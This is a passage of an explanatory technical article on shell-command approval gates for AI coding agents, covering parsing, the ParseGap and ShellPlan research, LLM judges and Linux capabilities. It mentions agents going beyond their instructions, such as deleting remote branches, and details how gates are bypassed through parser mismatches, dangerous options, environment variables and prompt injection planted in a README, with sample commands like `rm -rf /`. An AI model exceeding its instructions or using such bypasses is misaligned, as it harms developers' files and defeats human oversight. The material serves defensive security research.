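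Codex's subset is easier to implement correctly because its parser only has to match Bash on the simplest part of the language. Claude Code can apply deny rules in more places and prompt the user less often, but more of its code has to match Bash's behavior.

### What the check catches

Parsing most often helps with chains of commands. In OpenAI's example, a user has allowed `git add`, and the command line is `git add . && rm -rf /`. A check of only the start of the line would approve all of it. Codex splits the line into two commands and finds that the allow rule doesn't cover `rm -rf /`.

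Substitutions are harder to spot by eye. In `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, the substitution is inside a quoted string passed to `echo`, which only prints text. Bash runs `git clean -f` first, deleting files that git isn't tracking. The tree shows `git clean -f` as a command inside the string. With an ask rule for `git clean`, Claude Code asks about this line as well.

The open-source gate runok, which uses tree-sitter and can plug into Claude Code, unwraps nested commands repeatedly. Given `sudo bash -c 'rm -rf /'`, it removes `sudo`, parses the string passed to `bash -c`, finds `rm -rf /` and denies it. A rule for `rm` that checked only the first word would miss this command because the first word is `sudo`.

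A syntax tree can also prevent false alarms. According to runok's documentation, an earlier version of Claude Code asked for approval to run an allowed `git log` command because the model had put a comment on the line above it. It also asked about `git log --oneline -5 && echo "---" && git status`, apparently because the quoted dashes looked like a disguised option. A parser ignores the comment and treats `---` as an argument of `echo`.

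Checking the syntax tree works best when the user has named the programs to deny. A deny rule for `curl`, which transfers data over the network, applies whether `curl` comes first, after a pipe or inside a loop, as long as the name appears in the tree.

### Verdicts on the five commands

Suppose the rules allow `git status`, `grep`, `head`, `sort` and `npm test`, and no rule mentions `rm`, `sudo` or `mount`. The algorithm then gives these answers:

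| Sample command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `git status`, then `grep` piped into `head` | allow | Three plain commands, each with an allow rule |
| 2. `sort -o names.txt names.txt` | allow | Plain words that match the rule for `sort` |
| 3. `npm test` | allow | Plain words that match the rule for `npm test` |
| 4. `rm -r "$OUT"/*` | ask | A variable, a wildcard and no matching rule |
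| 5. `sudo mount /dev/sdb1 /mnt` | ask | No matching rule for `sudo` or for `mount` |

The first verdict is right, since the gate has the complete argv of all three programs. Claude Code would run this line even without the user's rules, because each part is in its read-only set.

The second is acceptable, but for a weak reason. Whoever put `sort` on the list probably expected it to print sorted lines, but here it overwrites a file. The gate parses the command correctly but has no information about what `-o` does. The user could add an "ask" rule for `sort -o`, which would change the verdict to "ask" because the strictest result takes precedence. However, a prefix rule like this works only when `-o` comes directly after `sort`.

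The syntax tree for `npm test` contains only those two words. It doesn't include the project's `package.json` or anything the tests run, so allowing the command means trusting both. An agent fixing a test has to run the command many times, so most users will want an allow rule, and Claude Code's prompt for this command offers to save one.

The fourth verdict is the most useful of the five, because this command deletes the user's files if `OUT` is unset. The gate would return "ask" even if the user had allowed `rm -r`, since the variable and the wildcard each lead to that verdict. But the prompt shows `"$OUT"/*`, and a person who assumes that an earlier step set the variable may well approve it. Refusing the command and giving the model a reason would be better, so that it writes the path out. Both runok and Codex let a rule include an explanation that can suggest an alternative. If the model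 then proposes `rm -r build/app.css build/app.js`, the gate and the person can both check exactly which files the command would delete.

For the fifth command, the gate removes `sudo`, finds `mount` with its two arguments, and asks the user for approval because it has no rule for either program. If the user had denied `mount`, the gate would refuse the command despite the `sudo`. A person has to judge whether `/dev/sdb1` is the right disk. If `sudo` doesn't require a password on the machine, this prompt is the last chance to stop the agent from running a program as root.

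## What a syntax tree cannot show about a command

The gate described above parses `sort -o names.txt names.txt` and `npm test` correctly and allows both, although the first overwrites a file and the second runs whatever code the project supplies. A syntax tree shows which programs a line names and which words they will receive, but what those programs do depends on things that aren't in the tree.

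A harmful command can get past a syntax check for four reasons:

- The gate's parser divides the text differently from Bash.
- A familiar program has options that write files or start other programs.
- The command runs code from the project.
- Something outside the line, such as an environment variable, changes what the command does.

A better parser would fix the first of these and help a little with the last, but it would do nothing about program options or project code.

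### How ParseGap counts a violation

Li built ParseGap to measure how often the gates of eight coding agents approve commands they shouldn't. ParseGap gives each command to the agent's unmodified checker and records the verdict. Separately, it runs the same text in Bash 5.2, inside a container with no network and a freshly reset workspace. It logs every program that starts and compares the files in the workspace and a few monitored places outside it before and after the run.

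A policy defines which effects are forbidden. Most of Li's results use a read-only policy, under which a command may start only listed inspection programs, such as `cat` and `grep`, and may not make a lasting change to any file. Let E(s, m) be the set of effects that Bash produces when it runs the text s on a machine in state m. Li calls s active if E(s, m) contains a forbidden effect. A gate commits a violation on s if s is active and the gate allows it.

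An attack that does nothing because of a typo counts neither for nor against a gate. Of the 4,546 attack commands in Li's six test suites, 4,174 were active. The definition of a violation also excludes any "ask" verdict, even if a tired person would have approved the command. It excludes reading files outside the workspace too, so an approved `cat` that prints the developer's SSH key doesn't count.

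Li traced the failures to 17 root causes. Seven were mismatches between a parser and Bash, and one was a fault in how an agent combined its rules. Five involved program options, environment variables or redirections. Two were in Codex, whose allow rules turned off its sandbox and whose classifier for dangerous commands had gaps. The remaining two were permissive default settings for running without a person present.

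### When the parser and Bash disagree

Bash parses the approved text again, so an unchecked command can run if Bash and the gate's parser disagree. Li found such a defect in tree-sitter's Bash grammar. For certain input, the parser absorbs a second command into the arguments of the first, so the tree has no node for the second command and no rule can match it. The defect affected Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. Both had explicit deny rules for the hidden command, and Mistral Vibe also had 15 hand-written checks for individual programs, but none of these could catch the command because they all work on the tree.

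KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes two related flaws that became public in October 2026. In Mistral Vibe, Bash ran a command that the parser had treated as plain data. Roo Code rewrote part of the text before checking it, so the text it checked differed from the text Bash received.

Building a syntax tree still seems to help a great deal. One of Li's suites contains 405 active commands that combine various features of shell syntax. Roo Code and Cline, which don't build a tree, allowed 56% and 44% of them. Five of the six agents that do build one allowed between 1.5% and 4%. The sixth, Qwen Code, allowed 55%. Li attributes Qwen Code's high rates on two other suites to the way it combines its rules, and the same fault may explain its high rate here. The agents differ in more than their parsers, so these results show only roughly how much a tree helps.

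A better parser could fix nearly all problems of this class. The maintainers of tree-sitter's grammar can correct a known mismatch, and every agent that adopts the new version benefits. A gate can limit the damage from unknown mismatches by accepting only a small part of the language, as Codex does. Aliases remain a problem because the command's text alone doesn't reveal them. A harness could also avoid the second parse, as Li's ShellPlan does.

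### Options that write files or start programs

The manual page for `sort`, *sort(1)*, lists the option `-o`, which makes sample command 2 overwrite its file. It also lists an option that names a program for `sort` to run when it compresses its temporary files. A program that seems read-only can therefore write a file or start another program.

In the tree, `-o` looks no different from `-r`, which reverses the order of the lines. For some programs, a word's position alone determines whether it names an input file or an output file.

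To measure this class, Li assembled 55 active commands that used only programs on the read-only policy's allow list. The checkers split these commands into the same words as Bash did. Every checker still allowed some of them:

- Continue allowed 9.
- Mistral Vibe allowed 20.
- The other six allowed between 39 and 47.

In 18 of the 55 cases, the forbidden effect was starting another program. Mistral Vibe allowed 7 of those 18, and the six more permissive checkers allowed between 8 and 16. (Li gives no separate figure for Continue.) In live tests with some of the agents, an allowed program started another that the user's rules expressly forbade. The forbidden program's name appeared in the command only as part of an argument, so the rules didn't match it.

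Li's own work offers good evidence that parsing isn't the problem here. An early version of ShellPlan that had no rules about individual programs' options allowed 32 of the 55 commands.

A gate has to deal with this class one program at a time. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before running `ps`, which lists running processes, if an argument could make it print environment variables. It also asks before running `file`, which identifies file types, if an option would make it open further paths. Older versions of Claude Code do not recognize one way of writing the `ps` option, so Anthropic evidently extends these checks over time.

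No list of dangerous options can safely be assumed complete. Mistral Vibe has 15 checks of this kind, which probably help explain why it did better than most, but 20 of the 55 commands still got through. A gate can instead fail closed by listing the options known to be harmless and asking about all others. The list has to match the installed program, since the same name can refer to versions with different options. Li had to set aside three test commands because they used macOS options that the GNU versions reject.

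*Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (SC Media, 2026) describes an earlier survey that reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The security company Adversa AI tested 11 agents with five classes of bypass, including destructive options of ordinary programs, and only Continue blocked every test. Continue also allowed the fewest of Li's 55 commands, but it still allowed nine, so its clean result in the earlier survey depended on which commands were tested.

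### Approved commands that run project code

`npm test` runs a command from `package.json`, which can be anything. The example in npm's documentation is `node test.js`, which runs a JavaScript file. npm passes the command to another shell, `/bin/sh` by default, which parses it without going through the gate. Even with npm's `ignore-scripts` setting on, `npm test` still runs this command and skips only the scripts that a project can attach before and after the test.

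A gate could also open `package.json` and check the stored command. In the documentation's example, it would find two plain words, `node` and `test.js`. To check further, it would have to analyze the JavaScript in `test.js`, the libraries that file loads, and any programs those libraries start.

The agent can usually edit the files that a command like `npm test` runs. An agent that may write to `test.js` and run `npm test` without asking can therefore run any code it can write, with all the developer's permissions. Even if the user has a deny rule for `rm`, JavaScript can delete files without calling `rm`. The same is true of Python's test runner pytest, `make`, and most other tools that build or test software. A better shell parser would not prevent this, because the parser already reads the shell command correctly.

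A gate can record which version of a script a person has approved and require new approval when the file changes. This is useful for a deployment script that rarely changes, but much less so for tests the agent is supposed to fix, since the agent changes the code before nearly every run.

### Why no checker can predict every program

Much more powerful checkers analyze the project's code as well as the shell command. They find many problems, but none can be right about every program.

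Suppose someone has written a perfect checker called `safe`. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns true exactly when running that program will leave the file `notes.txt` in place. Someone else could then write this program, which includes a copy of the checker and applies it to the program's own text:

```
program contrary:
    if safe(contrary):
        delete notes.txt
    else:
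        stop
```

The program deletes the file if `safe` returns true and stops without deleting it if `safe` returns false. Both answers are wrong, so no perfect checker can exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 and is closely related to the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish. Henry Rice later generalized it to show that any question about what programs do is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all of them.

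Despite this result, a checker can still be right about `echo hello` and most of the simple commands an agent proposes. Real computers also have finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through every state a machine might enter, though there are far too many for this to be practical. The proof also assumes that the checker must answer yes or no. A checker that can also answer "unknown" can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it will sometimes ask for confirmation of a harmless one.

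Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, describes a gate of this kind. If a command contains a pipeline, a subshell or a command substitution, the gate labels it "undecidable" instead of guessing at its effects. The label is looser than the mathematical term, because many of these commands would be easy to judge with a better analysis than the gate performs.

A test can also download a file and act on its contents. No analysis of the code can reveal those contents, because the server hasn't sent them when the check runs.

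An alternative is to run the command and judge what it did. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model a report of a command's observed effects. If the model approves, the system keeps the changed state and returns the output to the agent. Otherwise, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. This avoids predicting what the code will do, but the report covers only one run. A command can set something up that takes effect at the next build, commit or login. The system instructs the model to look for such delayed behavior and not to treat the absence of a network or credential effect in the report as proof that the command is safe.

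### State outside the line

Many programs take settings from environment variables. Git, for example, uses one to choose the program that displays its output. Someone who can change that variable can make an approved `git` command start a program of their choice, and nothing in the `git` command shows the change.

This happened in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. @IT, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Cursor ran the shell builtins that set variables without asking the user, even when they weren't on the allow list. An attacker could leave instructions in a README that led the agent to change a variable, so that an approved command would later run the attacker's code. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, said the attack worked even when the allow list was empty. It reported the problem in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3, in January 2026. Cursor now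 requires approval for anything its parser can't classify, and its documentation describes the allow list as best-effort.

Neither step in that attack looks alarming alone, and a gate that judges each command separately doesn't connect them. Jing's gate has the same weakness within a single line, because it splits a sequence of commands at semicolons and judges each one independently. If one command changes `PATH`, the gate ignores the change when it interprets a program name in the next. It also models only files and programs, so it doesn't account for the effects of a network request.

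A parser can help where the change is visible in the text. Claude Code asks before running a command that sets certain variables, including `PATH` and `IFS`, which controls how Bash splits words. But the state may have come from a startup file, an earlier session or the project's own git configuration. To track all of it, a gate would need a model of the shell's state, like the one in Greenberg and Blatt's Smoosh, and a list of the settings each program reads. The harness could more simply start every command with a fixed set of environment variables. That removes one source of surprises, but configuration files can still affect what a command does.

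ParseGap covers only part of this class. It tests variables that a command sets on its own line, but Li assumes that the environment inherited from the developer is trustworthy. The tests therefore largely exclude attacks like the one on Cursor, in which an earlier command prepares the environment.

### The cost of asking more often

A gate could avoid every violation by asking about every command, but users would soon stop reading the prompts. The "ask" list then works almost like an allow list, and according to *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), the deny list becomes the part of the gate users depend on.

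In Li's tests, deny lists stopped fewer attacks than read-only policies. On a suite of 968 active attacks, Gemini CLI allowed 4% under the read-only policy and 22% under a policy built around deny rules for ten programs, including `rm` and `curl`. Codex's rate rose from 2% to 7%. An attacker who can't use a forbidden program can often get the same effect from one that isn't on the list.

The number of unnecessary questions matters for safety as well as convenience. Li tested the checkers on ordinary commands under the read-only policy. An ideal checker would allow all 161 read-only commands and none of the other 316. Escalating a command means passing it to a person instead of approving it automatically.

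| Agent | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other ordinary commands allowed (of 316) | Utility attacks allowed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 | 47 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 | 41 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 | 41 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 | 41 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 | 20 |
| Codex | 37 | 2 | 39 |

Four agents escalated under 4% of the read-only commands, but each allowed between 12 and 53 commands that weren't read-only. Codex allowed only 2 commands that weren't read-only, but it escalated 23% of the read-only ones. The table leaves out Cline because Li couldn't give it a matching policy. In its standard mode, Cline escalated none of the read-only commands and allowed 219 that weren't read-only.

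An agent that asks for approval more often doesn't always make fewer mistakes. Continue escalated more read-only commands than Roo Code but also allowed more of the commands that were not read-only. Codex escalated the most and still allowed 39 of the 55 utility attacks, probably because it is strict mainly about shell syntax, while these attacks can do damage with plain words that match a prefix rule.

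The rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. Continue escalated 11% of the 161 commands in this test, but 68% of read-only steps (384 of 564) when Li replayed recorded sessions of agents fixing real software. A developer choosing a gate would learn more by testing it on a week of their own commands than from the table.

### Advisories, fixes and open doubts

After removing duplicates, Li also counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass a coding agent's shell approval. Ten widely used agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, accounted for 58. The other 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that also runs shell commands.

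Two thirds of the advisories concern one project, so the count gives little evidence of how often a typical agent fails. A project can have many advisories because its code is weak, or because many people examine it and its maintainers publish the findings. The advisories are better evidence that the same kinds of mistake recur. Li replayed 33 active examples from published advisories against the eight checkers. For agents still under development, Li used versions from November 2026. Continue allowed 2 of the examples, while Cline and Qwen Code allowed 21 each.

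Fixes have been uneven. In Vibe 2.25.4, released about a month before the advisory appeared, Mistral fixed the flaw that KIberblick describes. Li found the separate tree-sitter defect in the later version 3.1.4. Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026, so the version Li tested is the last and will get no security updates. Continue's repository is archived too. Google may not fix Gemini CLI either. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Google deprecated the program instead of patching an unrelated flaw in its plugin system.

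Li privately reported the new defects to the vendors and the maintainers of tree-sitter's grammar on November 22, 2026, under a 90-day embargo that would end on February 20, 2027. None of them appears to have replied publicly or released a fix so far. Until the embargo ends, the preprint withholds the inputs that trigger the unpatched flaws, so other researchers can't fully check the parser results. The utility results are easier to check because they rely largely on options that the programs' manuals describe.

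The paper has one author, Li, and doesn't appear to have been peer-reviewed. Li also designed ShellPlan, which does very well on the same tests, so an independent set of commands would make the comparison more convincing. Independent commands matter less for the other agents' results, since ParseGap ran the vendors' own checkers and recorded what Bash did. Those results apply only to the versions tested, on Linux, and not to Claude Code or Cursor. Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

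Li confirmed that the failures can occur with a real model in control. Li ran each of the eight agents with two models, and all 16 combinations produced at least one forbidden effect. In seven of the agents, Li had configured rules or a read-only mode that should have prevented the effect, but 56 of the 66 trials under those restrictions still produced it. Most of the failed attempts ended because the model declined to run the command, and a gate blocked the original command in only one kind of case. However, Li had asked the models directly to run the test commands, so the trials don't indicate how often an agent would propose such a command during normal work or after reading a malicious file.

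## Running the checked command without a shell

In the gate algorithm described earlier, the harness passes the approved text to Bash, which parses it a second time. A harness that has already worked out argv can avoid the second parse by calling execve itself, because that system call takes a list of words rather than shell text.

Most programming languages make it easy to run a command without a shell. According to the Python documentation, the language's library for starting programs never calls a shell unless the programmer asks for one, so arguments can safely contain characters that have a special meaning in the shell. The list `["grep", "-n", "&&", "build.sh"]` always starts `grep` with `&&` as its search text, because no later parser can treat `&&` as an operator.

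However, the shell handles pipes, wildcards, variables and redirections. Without a shell, `grep TODO *.c` looks for a file literally named `*.c`. A harness has to give up these features or provide them itself. ShellPlan, the gate that Li built alongside ParseGap, provides them for a limited part of Bash. It parses the command once into a plan, checks the plan, and starts the programs in it.

ShellPlan can still misread a line, but it runs the same interpretation that it checked. The output may be wrong, but no unchecked command runs.

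### From text to plan

Li defines a plan with a short grammar, written here with the pipe in quotation marks:

```
P ::= c  or  P ; P  or  P && P  or  P || P  or  P "|" P
c ::= ⟨A, w0 w1 ... wn, R⟩
```

A plan P is a single command c, or two smaller plans joined by an operator. A command consists of its leading variable assignments (A), its words (w0 to wn) and its redirections in order (R). The program name w0 must be plain text. The other words may contain variables, wildcards and command substitutions, and each substitution contains another plan. This inner plan is smaller than the outer one, so a recursive check eventually finishes.

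The grammar excludes loops, functions and commands whose program name comes from a variable, such as `$CC main.c`. ShellPlan escalates lines that use `~`, brace expansion, `$?` (the last exit status) or `cd`.

ShellPlan checks the whole plan before running any of it. Like Bash, it then expands the words of each command when it reaches that command, and it checks the resulting argv just before execve. This second check can catch a wildcard that has matched a file with a name like `-delete`. A gate without access to the final argv can only guard against this by asking the user.

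An experimental package from OpenAI, codex-shell-tool-mcp, avoids the double parse in the opposite way, by keeping a modified Bash as the only parser. This Bash requests a decision at each execve call, which allows all of Bash's syntax and gives the check the final argv. But Bash runs redirections and builtins without calling execve, so the check doesn't cover them, and the package runs its Bash inside a sandbox. The check also can't reject a whole line in advance, so the first two commands may have run by the time it refuses the third.

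### Options, redirections and Git

Correct parsing wouldn't stop `sort` from overwriting a file, so ShellPlan also has a list of permitted options for each of 20 utilities. Any option not on the list leads to escalation. The list for `sort` leaves out `-o` and the option that names a compression program. `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, may take only one file name, because it would write to a second. Scripts for the text editor `sed` can write files and run programs, so ShellPlan relies on a built-in `sed` mode that rejects such scripts.

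Every program must also be stored outside the workspace, so a project can't substitute its own `git`. Interpreters such as `python` and programs that start other programs, such as `xargs`, always lead to escalation.

ShellPlan opens the files in redirections itself. Under a read-only policy, output may go only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. A policy can instead allow writing in the workspace, which is harder to check, because a path can look safe when ShellPlan checks it and lead elsewhere a moment later. For example, another process might replace a directory with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) to the developer's home directory. ShellPlan therefore checks the path twice, and the check at opening time has several steps:

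1. It starts at the top of the workspace and opens one directory at a time, refusing to follow symbolic links.
2. It opens the file without emptying it.
3. It confirms that this is an ordinary file with only one name. A file can have a second name, called a hard link, in another directory, so a write inside the workspace could change a file that also belongs somewhere else.
4. Only then does it empty the file for the new output.

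Li tested this with a process that kept swapping a directory for a link while ShellPlan tried to write to it. ShellPlan wrote nothing outside the workspace in 1,000 rounds, but in 741 of them it crashed with an unhandled error because the directory had vanished during a check.

Git needs a separate check because a repository's configuration can name programs for Git to run, for instance to filter files or display differences. Before it starts any `git` command, ShellPlan lists the settings in the repository and any nested repositories, and continues only if every setting is on a list of harmless ones. It also forbids other commands in the same pipeline from writing files while `git` runs, since they could change the configuration after the check. Li tested each of the 85 permitted settings with nine Git subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program.

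A gate like this covers only commands that the model proposes. Li found that Codex's own startup check of a repository could run a program named in the Git configuration, outside the sandbox and before the model had received its first request. ShellPlan couldn't have checked that call.

### Two theorems and what they assume

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The paper includes only proof sketches, and Li plans to release the full proofs later.

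ShellPlan never passes any part of a line to a shell, so only its own interpretation of the line applies. If it rejects the line, it starts none of the commands and opens none of the redirection targets. If it accepts the line, every process it starts directly is either a command that passed the checks or one of a few fixed, read-only queries, such as the one that lists Git's settings.

This theorem doesn't depend on how `sort` or `git` behaves. It also doesn't limit what a program does once it is running.

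Under the effect containment theorem, if every command in an accepted plan is one of the 20 utilities, then no unexpected program runs, and the plan can write only to approved redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and Git's index file, which `git status` and `git diff` may refresh. The theorem makes an exception for helper programs named in the developer's own configuration.

The effect-containment theorem assumes that the attacker controls only files in the workspace and text the agent reads, so the inherited environment variables, the developer's own settings and the installed programs are trustworthy. It also assumes that each utility, given only permitted options, behaves as its list implies.

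The assumption about utilities concerns real software, so a proof can't establish it. Li tested 1,213 options to see whether ShellPlan matched the installed programs on which options take the next word as a value. The final version had no mismatches, down from nine in an early round. That is good evidence that ShellPlan divides the arguments correctly, but it doesn't show that every permitted option is harmless. Neither theorem limits which files an accepted command may read.

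npm and pytest fall outside the effect-containment theorem because they run the project's code, and no list of options limits what that code does. The shell that `npm test` starts doesn't contradict the single-interpretation theorem, because npm passes it the text and ShellPlan doesn't. Li measured the gap on recorded agent sessions with a policy that allowed pytest. Apart from refreshes of Git's index, 44 of the 398 accepted commands had effects that the policy prohibits, and all 44 were runs of pytest. None of the 348 commands that the theorem covers had such an effect.

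### The sample commands in ShellPlan

For `git status && grep -rn TODO src | head -5`, the plan has the same shape as the syntax tree. The read-only policy permits all three programs. Assuming the list for `head` includes `-5`, an old way of writing `-n 5`, ShellPlan accepts the line. It examines the repository's configuration, starts `git` and waits for it to finish. If `git` succeeds, ShellPlan creates a pipe, then starts `grep` to write to it and `head` to read from it.

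ShellPlan escalates `sort -o names.txt names.txt` because of the `-o`, although the earlier gate allowed it. If the policy lets the agent write in the workspace, the model could send the output to a new file with `sort names.txt > sorted.txt`. But if it ran `sort names.txt > names.txt`, ShellPlan, like Bash, would empty the file before `sort` could read it. A refusal can therefore lead a model to replace a safe command with a destructive one, so the refusal message should suggest a safe alternative.

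If a policy permits `npm test`, ShellPlan starts npm directly. For this command, direct execution adds almost no protection compared with checking the command and then passing it to Bash.

Li's policies either omit `rm` or deny it, so `rm -r "$OUT"/*` doesn't run. ShellPlan does the expansion itself, so if a policy allowed `rm`, a rule could check the list of files before `rm` started and reject any path outside the workspace. With `OUT` unset, that list would contain `/home`. Li describes no such rule for `rm`, so a user who only allowed `rm` would not get this protection.

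### What ShellPlan blocks and what it costs

Li, who designed ShellPlan, also ran these tests. ShellPlan accepted none of the 4,174 active attack commands from the ParseGap suites. It escalated 12 of the 161 ordinary read-only commands (about 7%), about a third as many as Codex escalated on the same commands. It allowed none of the 316 commands that weren't read-only.

Li also had ten language models carry out complete tasks, with no person available to approve anything. Each model attempted nine attack tasks and ten benign ones under each of four arrangements:

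| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Benign tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Smaller models accounted for most of the drop in completed benign tasks. The six frontier models completed all 60 tasks without a gate and 56 with ShellPlan, while the four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 to 18. Frontier models could usually rewrite a command that ShellPlan refused, but smaller models often failed to.

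In four of the ten benign tasks, the models were told to use syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support, and these tasks account for 15 of the 19 lost completions. The total therefore probably overstates how many completions a capable model would lose on ordinary work, but the loss is serious for someone running a small model on their own machine.

Results on recorded sessions were more mixed. ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but 0 of 108 in sessions from the agent OpenHands. This is the most convincing part of the evaluation because Li set the test plan before running it.

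The OpenHands result occurred because every command in those sessions begins with `cd` into the project directory, followed by `&&`, and ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`. To support it, ShellPlan would have to track the working directory and interpret every later path accordingly. `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines and wasn't on the policy's list, caused 198 of the 221 escalations across both sets of sessions. Both problems can be fixed, but until then an OpenHands user would have to approve every command.

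ShellPlan also has to imitate Bash correctly. On the SWE-bench sessions, its output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons. On a separate collection of 1,523 commands, it accepted 434 and got one clearly wrong. A substitution inside a pipeline received empty input, so the line printed `test=` where Bash prints `test=hello world`. An error like this could mislead an agent.

The zero reported for attacks applies to the final version of ShellPlan. Li found 8 security flaws in the first review of the code, including a way to write outside the workspace through hard links, and 6 more in the second. In the third, Li found one remaining gap, in how ShellPlan recognizes Git's own directories. The decline is encouraging, but the same person designed, attacked and repaired the program, and outsiders might well find more flaws.

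### A language model as judge

ShellPlan can determine that a command will delete a branch, but not whether the user wanted it deleted. A language model acting as a judge can consider the user's request as well as the command. In Li's test, models completed more benign tasks with the judge than with ShellPlan, but the judge stopped fewer attacks and was far slower.

Claude Code's auto mode includes a judge of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and tried to delete a group of them. Every part of that command was legitimate, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so auto mode blocks it.

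The judge first makes a quick yes-or-no decision to flag suspicious actions, then reconsiders only the flagged ones in a slower pass with written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, adding the slower pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

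A judge that reads text can be vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic gives its judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, removing tool output and the agent's own explanations. *Shall We Approve?* keeps shortened tool output and instructs its judge to treat it as evidence and ignore any instructions in it. Removing the output is safer because it doesn't depend on the judge obeying, but it also hides useful information. Anthropic's judge can examine a script the agent wrote, since writing it was a tool call, but if the agent runs a malicious test that was already in the project, the judge receives the command `npm test` without the test's code.

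Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers would probably do somewhat better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the testers' rejection rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, which fits the worry that people stop reading the prompts. In separate tests with attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode's judge still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it.

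The choice of model matters a great deal because models can judge the same actions very differently. Jing used an outside service to send three models 99 actions that a rule-based gate had denied. The share that a model would have run immediately ranged from 4% to 52.5%. Jing couldn't confirm which models had answered, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular product. ShellPlan's rules, by contrast, always give the same answer for the same command and machine state.

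### Dedicated tools in place of a shell

A harness can also reduce the number of shell commands an agent runs. Claude Code has separate tools for reading files, searching text and editing. A search request contains a pattern and a path in separate fields, so it needs no shell parsing. In auto mode, reading and searching skip the judge, and so do edits inside the project directory.

These tools could replace much of what the sample commands do. A search tool can find every TODO in `src`. A deletion tool that takes a list of paths would avoid the accident with `OUT`, because its fields hold literal paths rather than variables that might be unset. ShellPlan increases the need for such tools. In one test, it accepted only 2 of 20 ordinary workspace changes, even with permission to write in the workspace.

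The code behind a dedicated tool still has to check its arguments. A path inside the workspace may be a symbolic link that leads out of it, so paths passed to an editing tool need the same care as redirections in ShellPlan. Jing's gate accepts requests either as shell text or in a structured form with an operation, absolute paths and typed arguments. Testing showed that two parts of the system used one field differently, and the same request got opposite verdicts depending on its form.

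Dedicated tools also cannot replace the compiler or the test runner, which have to run as programs. Anthropic justifies unchecked edits inside the project by noting that the user can review them through version control, but an agent normally runs the tests before anyone has reviewed the changes.

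## How Linux capabilities divide the powers of root

Once a gate has allowed `npm test`, only the kernel can still block what the tests try to do. Besides file permissions, it checks capabilities, which govern administrative operations such as attaching a disk or reconfiguring the network.

### From all-powerful root to 41 capabilities

On a traditional Unix system, a program that needs to perform a single privileged operation has to run with all of root's power. *Linux Capabilities* (Hallyn and Morgan, 2008) gives the example of `ping`, which checks whether another machine responds over the network. `ping` needed permission to send specially built packets, so its file had the set-user-ID bit and it ran as root. An attacker might have used a suitable bug in `ping` to open a root shell.

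POSIX.1e, a draft standard from the 1990s, proposed splitting root's power into separate privileges. In *Linux-Privs*, Morgan (1997) set out to bring this model to Linux as closely as he could without open access to the draft. The standard was never approved. Hallyn and Morgan connect this with the decline of the rival commercial versions of Unix. Linux adopted capabilities anyway, in version 2.2 (1999).

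Linux capabilities were of little use at first because an administrator couldn't attach them to a program file. Linux 2.6.24 (2008) added this feature, called file capabilities. Hallyn and Morgan showed that an administrator could take the set-user-ID bit off `ping` and give its file only CAP_NET_RAW, the capability to use raw network sockets. `ping` still worked for ordinary users, but a bug in it no longer let an attacker change other people's files or load code into the kernel. Linux 4.3 (2015) added ambient capabilities, which a process can pass on to ordinary programs it starts. The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* now lists 41 capabilities. For example, CAP_KILL permits sending signals to any process, and CAP_SYS_TIME permits setting the clock.

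In computer science, "capability" also means a reference to a particular resource, together with permission to use it in certain ways. An open file handle is similar. A process can hold a read-only handle for one file and pass it to another process, which can then read that file and no others. CentOS's *Linux kernel capabilities FAQ* describes copying, transferring and revoking such references, and calls the Linux kind "something quite different". *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) adds these references, known as object capabilities, to Unix, so that a program can confine itself to the handles it already holds or later receives. A Linux capability permits a type of operation wherever the kernel requires that capability, and doesn't refer to any resource.

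### The check on one system call

In sample command 5, `sudo mount /dev/sdb1 /mnt`, the `mount` program runs as root and makes the `mount` system call. Before attaching the filesystem, the kernel checks whether the calling thread has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its effective set, one of each thread's five capability sets. (A thread is one line of execution within a process, and simple programs have only one.) If the capability is missing, the call fails with the error EPERM, which programs usually print as "Operation not permitted".

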